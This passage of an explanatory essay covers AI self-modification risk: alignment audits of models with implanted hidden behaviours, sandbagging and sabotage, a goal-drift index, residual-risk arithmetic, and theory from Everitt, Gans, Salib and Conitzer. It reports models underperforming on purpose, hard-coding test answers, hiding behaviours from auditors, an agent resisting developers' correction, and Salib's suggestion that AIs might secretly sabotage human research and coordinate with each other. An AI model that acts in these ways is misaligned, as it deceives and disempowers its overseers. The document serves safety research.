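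Another 2025 audit went much worse. The auditors had five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and had to identify those models and the tasks. They classified only one of the five models correctly. Sheshadri and colleagues note that studying the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify the underperforming models.

Human audits are slow, and a team can't repeat one after learning the answer, so researchers have built AI agents to do the auditing. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) describes one that found seven of ten implanted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a person working with such an agent. The pair identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. With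 only three saboteurs in the test, a method that catches just 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment.

AuditBench is a larger and harder test, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through documents that described it or conversations that showed it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

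With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used a second AI model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% of audits of models trained on conversations with the stronger training.

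Tools that read or altered the models' activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, but lowered it by almost 4 points in the two groups with the stronger training against confession. Sometimes the agent had the right clue and didn't follow it up. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool pointed to patterns associated with competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

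One of the more encouraging results came from tests of a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, because it had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. It did better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then posed as one and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. In the fishing example, a tester also had to guess which circumstances would set off the bad behaviour, but here the model supplied them.

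A self-modifying agent with a checkpoint, such as the paperclip agent, could combine an audit with a comparison between the modified model and the original, which none of AuditBench's tools made. Every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the auditor would report one in a model that has none. If the auditor never made that mistake, and if its 58.0% success rate applied to changes of goal, a clean audit would lower a 2% probability of a changed goal to about 0.9%. With the 22.2% rate from the hardest group, the probability would fall only to 1.6%. Sheshadri and colleagues add that real changes may be more diffuse than the ones they implanted, and therefore harder to find.

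### A number for goal drift

An agent that modifies itself every day may not have time for a full audit each time, so a single number to monitor would be useful. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, March 2026) proposes one called the Goal Drift Index, which compares a model's current answers with its first ones and adds up four kinds of change.

| Component | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
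| Semantic | Distance between the meanings of the answers, as a language model represents them | 0.38 |
| Distributional | Change in the overall spread of recent answers | 0.29 |
| Structural | Change in length, number of lines, lists and code blocks | 0.21 |
| Lexical | Change in how often each word occurs | 0.12 |

In the experiment, the language model Qwen3-8B worked on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question-answering. After each answer, it received a prompt with a description of problems and a request for a better attempt, for up to 20 rounds. The quality score rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, below the threshold of 0.44 that Sahoo and colleagues had set using a few labelled examples. They concluded that the model had improved while preserving its alignment.

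However, the index doesn't measure goals. If a model replaces a wrong solution to a mathematics problem with a longer, correct one, the index rises, although the model is still trying to solve the same problem. In the factory's all-metal sandbox, the metal-only planner would give the same answers as the original despite its different goal, so the index would be zero. Even a visible change of goal could have little effect on the index, because "Accept the offer of cheap plastic" and "Reject the offer of cheap plastic" have the same format and differ by one word.

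The weights are also a problem, because a complete change of format can add more to the index (0.21) than a change to an unrelated meaning (about 0.19). The semantic component is (1 − s)/2, where s is the similarity between two answers, and its weight is 0.38. Two answers with unrelated meanings have a similarity of about zero, so this component adds about 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19.

Two other measures in the study are easier to interpret. The quality score measures task performance. A separate set of checks counts broken rules, most of which also concern the task, such as the rule that a program must be valid Python. The truthfulness checks come closest to measuring a value. They recorded 170 violations, including 91 fabrications, while the average index for those tasks stayed below its threshold. A low index is therefore not evidence of honesty. The index hasn't necessarily failed, though, because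 a model whose first answers were just as unreliable hasn't drifted.

The experiment is also a weak test of self-modification. Sahoo and colleagues' "improved" model is the same model after another prompt, so the procedure is closer to revising an essay than to installing a new planner. They suggest that the model would probably have drifted more without the monitor, but they did not run that comparison. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

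One part of the design worth keeping is that the index compares each version with the first one, not just with its predecessor, which helps against small losses that add up. Sahoo and colleagues also recognise several of the limits, writing that the index measures distance from a starting point that may itself be misaligned, that a system designed to evade it might succeed, and that their framework is necessary but not sufficient.

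Researchers could test any such index more fairly on AuditBench's models, because they know exactly what was changed in each one. An index of goal drift should rise for the model with a secret loyalty to Russia and stay low for one that has only become better at arithmetic.

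## How much risk is left, and whether an agent would still upgrade

Even a good audit can miss a changed goal, so an agent that wants to improve itself has to decide how much risk to accept. For any one kind of damage, three probabilities give a rough estimate of the risk per upgrade:

residual risk = p(1 − d)(1 − r)

Here p is the chance that the change does this kind of damage, and d is the chance that tests detect the damage before adoption. If the tests miss it, r is the chance that somebody reverses the change before it causes harm that a rollback can't undo, such as a factory burning down.

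### An illustrative calculation

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a capable agent that modifies itself, so the numbers below are made up and only illustrate the argument.

| | Damage to competence | Change of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens, p | 30% | 2% |
| Chance that tests detect it, d | 99% | 50% |
| Chance of reversal after a miss, r | 95% | 10% |
| Residual risk per upgrade | 0.00015 | 0.009 |

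Damage to competence is 15 times as common as changed goals, but the residual risk from changed goals is 60 times as large. Tests miss 50% of changed goals and only 1% of damage to competence. When tests miss a changed goal, it is permanent in 90% of cases, compared with 5% for missed damage to competence.

Over n independent upgrades, the chance of at least one lasting harm is 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ, where R is the residual risk per upgrade. For 100 upgrades, the chance is about 1.5% for harm to competence and 60% for harm to goals.

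The two risks would be equal if tests detected about 99.2% of changed goals, if only one upgrade in 3,000 changed the goal, or if tests caught only 40% of the damage to competence. The last case is plausible for small losses and rare skills, which a short test usually misses. The argument that most of the remaining risk falls on goals therefore depends on tests of competence being good as well as tests of goals being poor.

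Rollback matters less to the comparison. Even if the agent could never reverse damage to competence, the residual risk to competence would rise only to 0.003, a third of the risk to goals.

### Unequal losses and shared errors

These figures treat every harm as equally bad. Suppose instead that lasting damage to competence reduces the factory's future output by a fifth, and that the metal-only planner reduces it by 90% by refusing cheap plastic. The expected loss per upgrade is then 0.003% of output from damaged competence and 0.81% from changed goals, 270 times as much. If a typical change of goal reduced output by only 1% and a typical failure of competence reduced it by 60%, the expected losses would be equal, and any milder change of goal would make competence the larger risk.

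The residual risk is also higher if the tests all miss the same changes. Seven independent tests that each caught half of all changed goals would catch 99.2% of them, because 0.5⁷ is about 0.008. But if one changed goal in ten involves something the agent never thought of, as with the plastic clips, no number of such tests will catch more than 90%. The residual risk then can't fall below 0.0018, which is 12 times the figure for competence.

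The same blind spot can also persist from one upgrade to the next. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent's tests catch every changed goal and an even chance that they catch none. Average detection is still 50%, but the chance of a lasting change over 100 upgrades falls from 60% to about 42%, because changes last only if the tests catch none. If such tests have rejected nothing over 100 upgrades, the agent should be worried. Tests that worked would have had an 87% chance of finding at least one changed goal, so the probability that the agent's tests catch none rises from 50% to about 88%. This assumes that the 2% estimate is right. The tests might instead have rejected nothing because upgrades hardly ever change the agent's goal.

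The probabilities may also change. Pu and colleagues point out that a revised improvement mechanism may try changes that the old one excluded, or relax the criteria for accepting them. Trying previously excluded changes could raise p, and relaxing the criteria would lower d, so a risk estimate based on the first ten upgrades could be much too low for the next ninety.

### From crude edits to a careful agent

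In experiments on weight editing, a single edit sometimes ruined a language model. These results are evidence about p, and only for the editing methods used. They don't show that an AI which edits itself will probably wreck itself, because the researchers applied an edit and measured the damage, whereas a careful agent can then discard the edit.

Testing also changes which kind of damage is common. Suppose there are 1,000 proposed changes with the illustrative probabilities and, for simplicity, that none does both kinds of damage and every sound change passes.

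| | Proposed | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged competence | 300 | 3 |
| Changed goal | 20 | 10 |
| Sound | 680 | 680 |

Among the changes that pass, changed goals outnumber damaged competence by more than three to one, although the proposals alone would suggest that competence is the bigger concern. An agent that keeps proposing changes until one passes adopts a changed goal 10 times in 693, or 1.4% of the time. Few of these changes are later reversed, so the remaining risk per adopted upgrade is 1.3%, not 0.9%. Over 100 adopted upgrades, the chance of at least one lasting goal change is about 73%.

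Testing would catch most of the side effects that made crude edits look dangerous, such as incoherent text or lost arithmetic skills. It would be much less reliable at catching the loss of a rarely used skill, a fault that appears only in the third year, or a shift in values that only a particular cue triggers.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a 2026 position paper, argues that a change which improves an agent's results now can damage its ability to learn later. A test of present performance can miss this damage. If the agent keeps enlarging the range of models it can adopt, a limited amount of corrective feedback may no longer generalise to new cases. The paperclip agent's new planner might fit ten years of delivery records perfectly and then fail to adjust when a supplier closes. To find this fault, the agent would have to test how well the candidate learns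 from new data. The fault would also make a changed goal harder to correct by further training.

Model-editing studies provide little evidence about the 2%, because they mostly measured abilities and factual answers, not values. The experiments on emergent misalignment did measure values, but they don't provide a base rate either, and a careful agent that recognised that kind of training data would avoid it.

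### Whether goals and competence can be separated

The calculation treats goals and competence separately, and a fair objection is that no clear line divides them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, redescribe changes in behaviour as changes of goal. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they do this with a utility function that rewards an agent for doing exactly what it does. A planner that leaves machines idle might therefore be a poor planner that wants paperclips, or a perfect planner that wants to do exactly what it does.

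The two planners would respond differently to a rollback, however, since only the one that wants paperclips has a reason to accept it. To estimate risk, the agent can count damage as damage to competence if the changed version would agree to a rollback once it understood the effects, and as a change of goal if it would refuse. This definition depends only on what the changed version would do, so it works even if no fact determines what that version "really" wants. It counts the change that produces a corrigible metal-only planner as damage to competence, which is an odd description but suits the risk estimate, because somebody can reverse the change.

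Some changes are still hard to classify as a loss of competence or a change of goal. For example, an upgrade might make the agent care half as much about next year's paperclips as about this year's. The definition counts this as a change of goal, though it could look like poor planning, because an impatient agent has no reason of its own to become patient again.

Damage can also come from the gate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes how the gap between a proxy and the real objective can lower an agent's true score, even though the agent has not modified its goals. In the factory, a gate that relies on the camera might keep selecting planners that spread clips out where the camera can see them instead of making more. Each planner still wants paperclips and would welcome a hand count that revealed the mistake. Suppose this happens in 5% of upgrades, tests catch half the cases,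 and somebody reverses 80% of the rest. The residual risk is 0.005, more than half the figure for goals.

The remaining risk therefore comes mainly from damage that tests miss and nobody reverses. Changed goals fit that description well, but so do some faults in the tests and some failures that destroy the factory before anyone can react, so the claim about goals is too narrow.

The lack of a clear division between skills and goals can even help the agent. If the same weights serve both, a change to the goal may disturb a skill that is easy to test. For example, several of the fine-tuned models that had become more deceptive would have failed a simple check on whether their answers made sense.

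### When self-modification is harmless in theory

Everitt and colleagues also asked when a rational agent would make a harmful change to itself on purpose. In their model, an agent takes an action in the world at each step and also chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. It can make any such change at any time. They compare three ways in which the agent could evaluate the future:

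- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It does best by installing a function that gives every outcome the highest possible value.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but predicts its actions as if it would always keep its current policy. It is indifferent between good and bad modifications, and may damage itself by accident.
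- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that a modified version will act differently.

The paper's example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface: typing a certain command makes its utility function always return 1. The hedonistic agent types the command, but the realistic agent doesn't, because it still values winning at chess and its successor would have no reason to win.

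Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will do just as well by its original utility function. They conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. Their analysis makes Omohundro's claim about goal preservation precise and shows that it fails for some kinds of agent.

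But the proof assumes that the agent knows how each modification will change it. The paperclip agent meets the other condition, since it judges the new planner by its present goal, but it doesn't know that the planner will value only metal clips. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. Their theorem rules out bad changes that the agent understands, but p in the risk formula covers changes it has misunderstood. The theorem also doesn't help developers who gave the agent the wrong goal, because a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

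### Agents that reason imperfectly

The theorem also requires the agent to choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that fall slightly short. The agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and discounts future utility by a factor γ < 1 per step, so its total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ). Its choices may be worse than the best available by up to ε, measured in utility discounted to the present.

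A loss of δ at step t counts today as only γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent tolerates losses up to ε, so the loss at step t can be as large as

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

Suppose each step is a year, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01. The agent can never have more than 10 units ahead of it, so its error is only 0.1% of the maximum. But from the 67th year on, the formula allows it to lose all 10 units. In the first year, a modification that will ruin everything 66 years later counts as a loss of less than 0.01 units, so the agent may carelessly adopt it.

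Losses from errors in knowledge don't grow this way. If the agent always makes the best choice according to its utility function, but that function is off by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With the same numbers, that is 0.2 units out of 10 at any time, with or without self-modification. Tětek and colleagues find that inaccurate beliefs about the environment and a wrong discount factor also cause losses that don't increase over time.

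A small flaw in an agent's decision-making can lead it to adopt a successor with a badly wrong goal, which again complicates the distinction between competence and goals. This also suggests that the agent should fix its decision-making before making more ambitious changes.

Tětek and colleagues give worst cases and stress that an agent need not perform this badly. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody can correct it. A frozen first version that could veto changes and restore the checkpoint would be able to correct it. But that version might tolerate the same losses unless it cared more about distant years than the agent does.

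They leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. Knowing about them might not help much, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would contain errors too.

### Reasons to hold back

An agent that recognises the danger might refuse to build a stronger successor. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) models this choice in a "jungle" economy, where the strong can take everything from the weak. A paperclip-making AI starts with no strength. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires switching on one whose goal is to accumulate power.

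The paperclip AI faces the same problem with a power-seeking specialist that humans face with AI. If switched on, the specialist would be stronger, have different goals, and take the paperclip AI's resources, so no paperclips would get made. The paperclip AI therefore leaves it off. It will switch on a research AI, which gains no power and so can't seize anything. The research AI won't switch on a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason the paperclip AI won't.

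Gans thought that if the paperclip AI instructed the specialist to hand over what it takes, the instruction would probably fail, because the specialist could never be certain that it had finished its job and might keep accumulating power in case it needed more. He acknowledged a more basic limit, which is that the danger of a power-seeking paperclip AI returns if an AI can improve as a single system and commit its improved self to the original goal. The year-ahead planner is an upgrade of that kind, so Gans's result doesn't apply to it directly.

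Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, considered Gans's assumptions too strong and made an argument that doesn't rely on them. An AI trained to make paperclips by bending metal may come to value bending for its own sake. If it trains a more capable successor with the same objective, the successor may discover casting, which makes paperclips faster, and come to value that instead. By the first AI's standard, the successor wastes metal. The first AI can copy the objective its makers wrote, but it can't easily copy the goal it learned, because that goal isn't stored separately in the network.

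Salib thinks that what an AI does about this depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the risk of doing so, and align an improved version with its own goals.

| Order of the capabilities | What the AI does | Danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk recognition, alignment | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk recognition | Improves without a pause | High |
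| Risk recognition, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Risk recognition, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment, risk recognition, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk recognition | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AIs to learn to recognise the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve themselves, and then to align the improved system, because he thinks each is harder than the last. To recognise the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also has to be able to do advanced machine learning research. Few of the possible capable successors would be aligned, so an AI will probably learn to build an unaligned one first. Humans show the same pattern, since most can follow the argument about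 AI risk, few can improve on the best AI, and none has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if they can influence it.

He also thinks the dangerous orders are less alarming than they look, because they are likely mainly if alignment is easy, in which case humans would probably solve it too. This doesn't fully follow, because the AI and its makers face different problems. An agent with a checkpoint and a simple goal may be able to align a successor with itself long before people can align either one with human values.

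### Replies to Salib

One reply is that many improvements hardly affect an AI's goals. The paperclip agent could buy faster processors, run more copies of itself or train small separate programs for narrow tasks. Salib accepts that better hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, although he thinks a mind that runs much faster might develop new priorities. Copies are riskier if the agent's goal refers to itself, because an agent that wants to maximise the number of clips it makes personally will create a rival by copying itself.

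When Salib posted a shorter version of the essay online, some readers suggested that the AI could change itself directly in small steps, keep backups and revert any change that went wrong. He replied on the AI Alignment Forum, as petersalib, that a successor with different goals would not want to revert, but this is a problem only if the successor controls the backups.

Salib also treats alignment as something an AI either has or hasn't solved, but an agent with tests and checkpoints can take a measured risk. Suppose a changed goal would cost the agent everything. If an upgrade raises output by a share g and has a residual risk R, it is worth taking on average when

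(1 + g)(1 − R) > 1.

If R is 0.009, the upgrade needs to raise output by only about 0.9%. Salib's argument is stronger for a successor trained from scratch, where a changed goal might be the usual result. If p rises to 50% and the other probabilities stay the same, R is 0.225 and the upgrade must raise output by 29%.

A series of such gambles can end badly even if each is worthwhile. If each of 100 upgrades raises output by 2%, the agent will make 2.9 times as many paperclips on average, but it has a 60% chance of losing everything. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would accept these odds, while one that only has to fill a fixed order would refuse because it has little use for the extra output.

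The agent can also wait. Suppose a year of research would raise its detection of changed goals to 99.2%, and it is planning for ten years. For an upgrade that raises output by 2%, waiting is better, because the agent gives up only one year of a small gain and avoids most of the risk. At a gain of about 10%, the two choices are nearly equal, and above that, upgrading immediately is better. On these numbers, Salib's pause makes sense for modest improvements but not for the large ones that people worry about most.

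### When others upgrade anyway

Shulman's point about competition also applies here, because an agent that would prefer to wait may have rivals that don't. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models the choice as a game in which two players, such as companies or countries, can each start a process of recursive self-improvement. A player gains 1 by starting a process, and every process started causes each player an expected damage of r.

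If the risks add up, starting a process changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. At r = 3/4, this creates a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players start and each ends up with −1/2, although both would have had 0 if neither had started. At r = 3/2, starting lowers a player's own result, so it is a mistake even for a selfish player.

The result changes if the two players' risks don't add together, for example because self-improvement is either always disastrous or never. Once one player has started, the other adds no risk by starting too and still gains 1. Even at r = 3/2, it is then stable for both to start. It is also stable for neither to start, which both players would prefer. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable, where if one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too.

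The same reasoning could apply to two AIs that share a design. If their upgrades are likely to have the same flaw, the second upgrade adds little danger, and one AI achieves little by holding back unless the other does too.

Salib thinks AIs might coordinate better than humans. The first AIs able to improve themselves would be few, exact copies could predict each other's choices, and AIs might show each other their code to prove what they intend. He also suggests that they could secretly sabotage human research to stop humans from creating stronger rivals.

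AI systems have shown little sign of such reluctance so far. When Conitzer asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch and then improve it, the system tried all kinds of improvements. This is weak evidence against Salib's prediction, because the new model was far less capable than the system that built it and posed no threat to it. Current systems may also lack the stable goals that would give them a reason to refuse.

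Showing code to a rival may not help much either, because, as Salib notes, it works only if the other AI can understand the relevant parts. An agent that can't tell from a candidate's weights whether the candidate still values plastic clips would have the same trouble checking a rival's promise not to upgrade.
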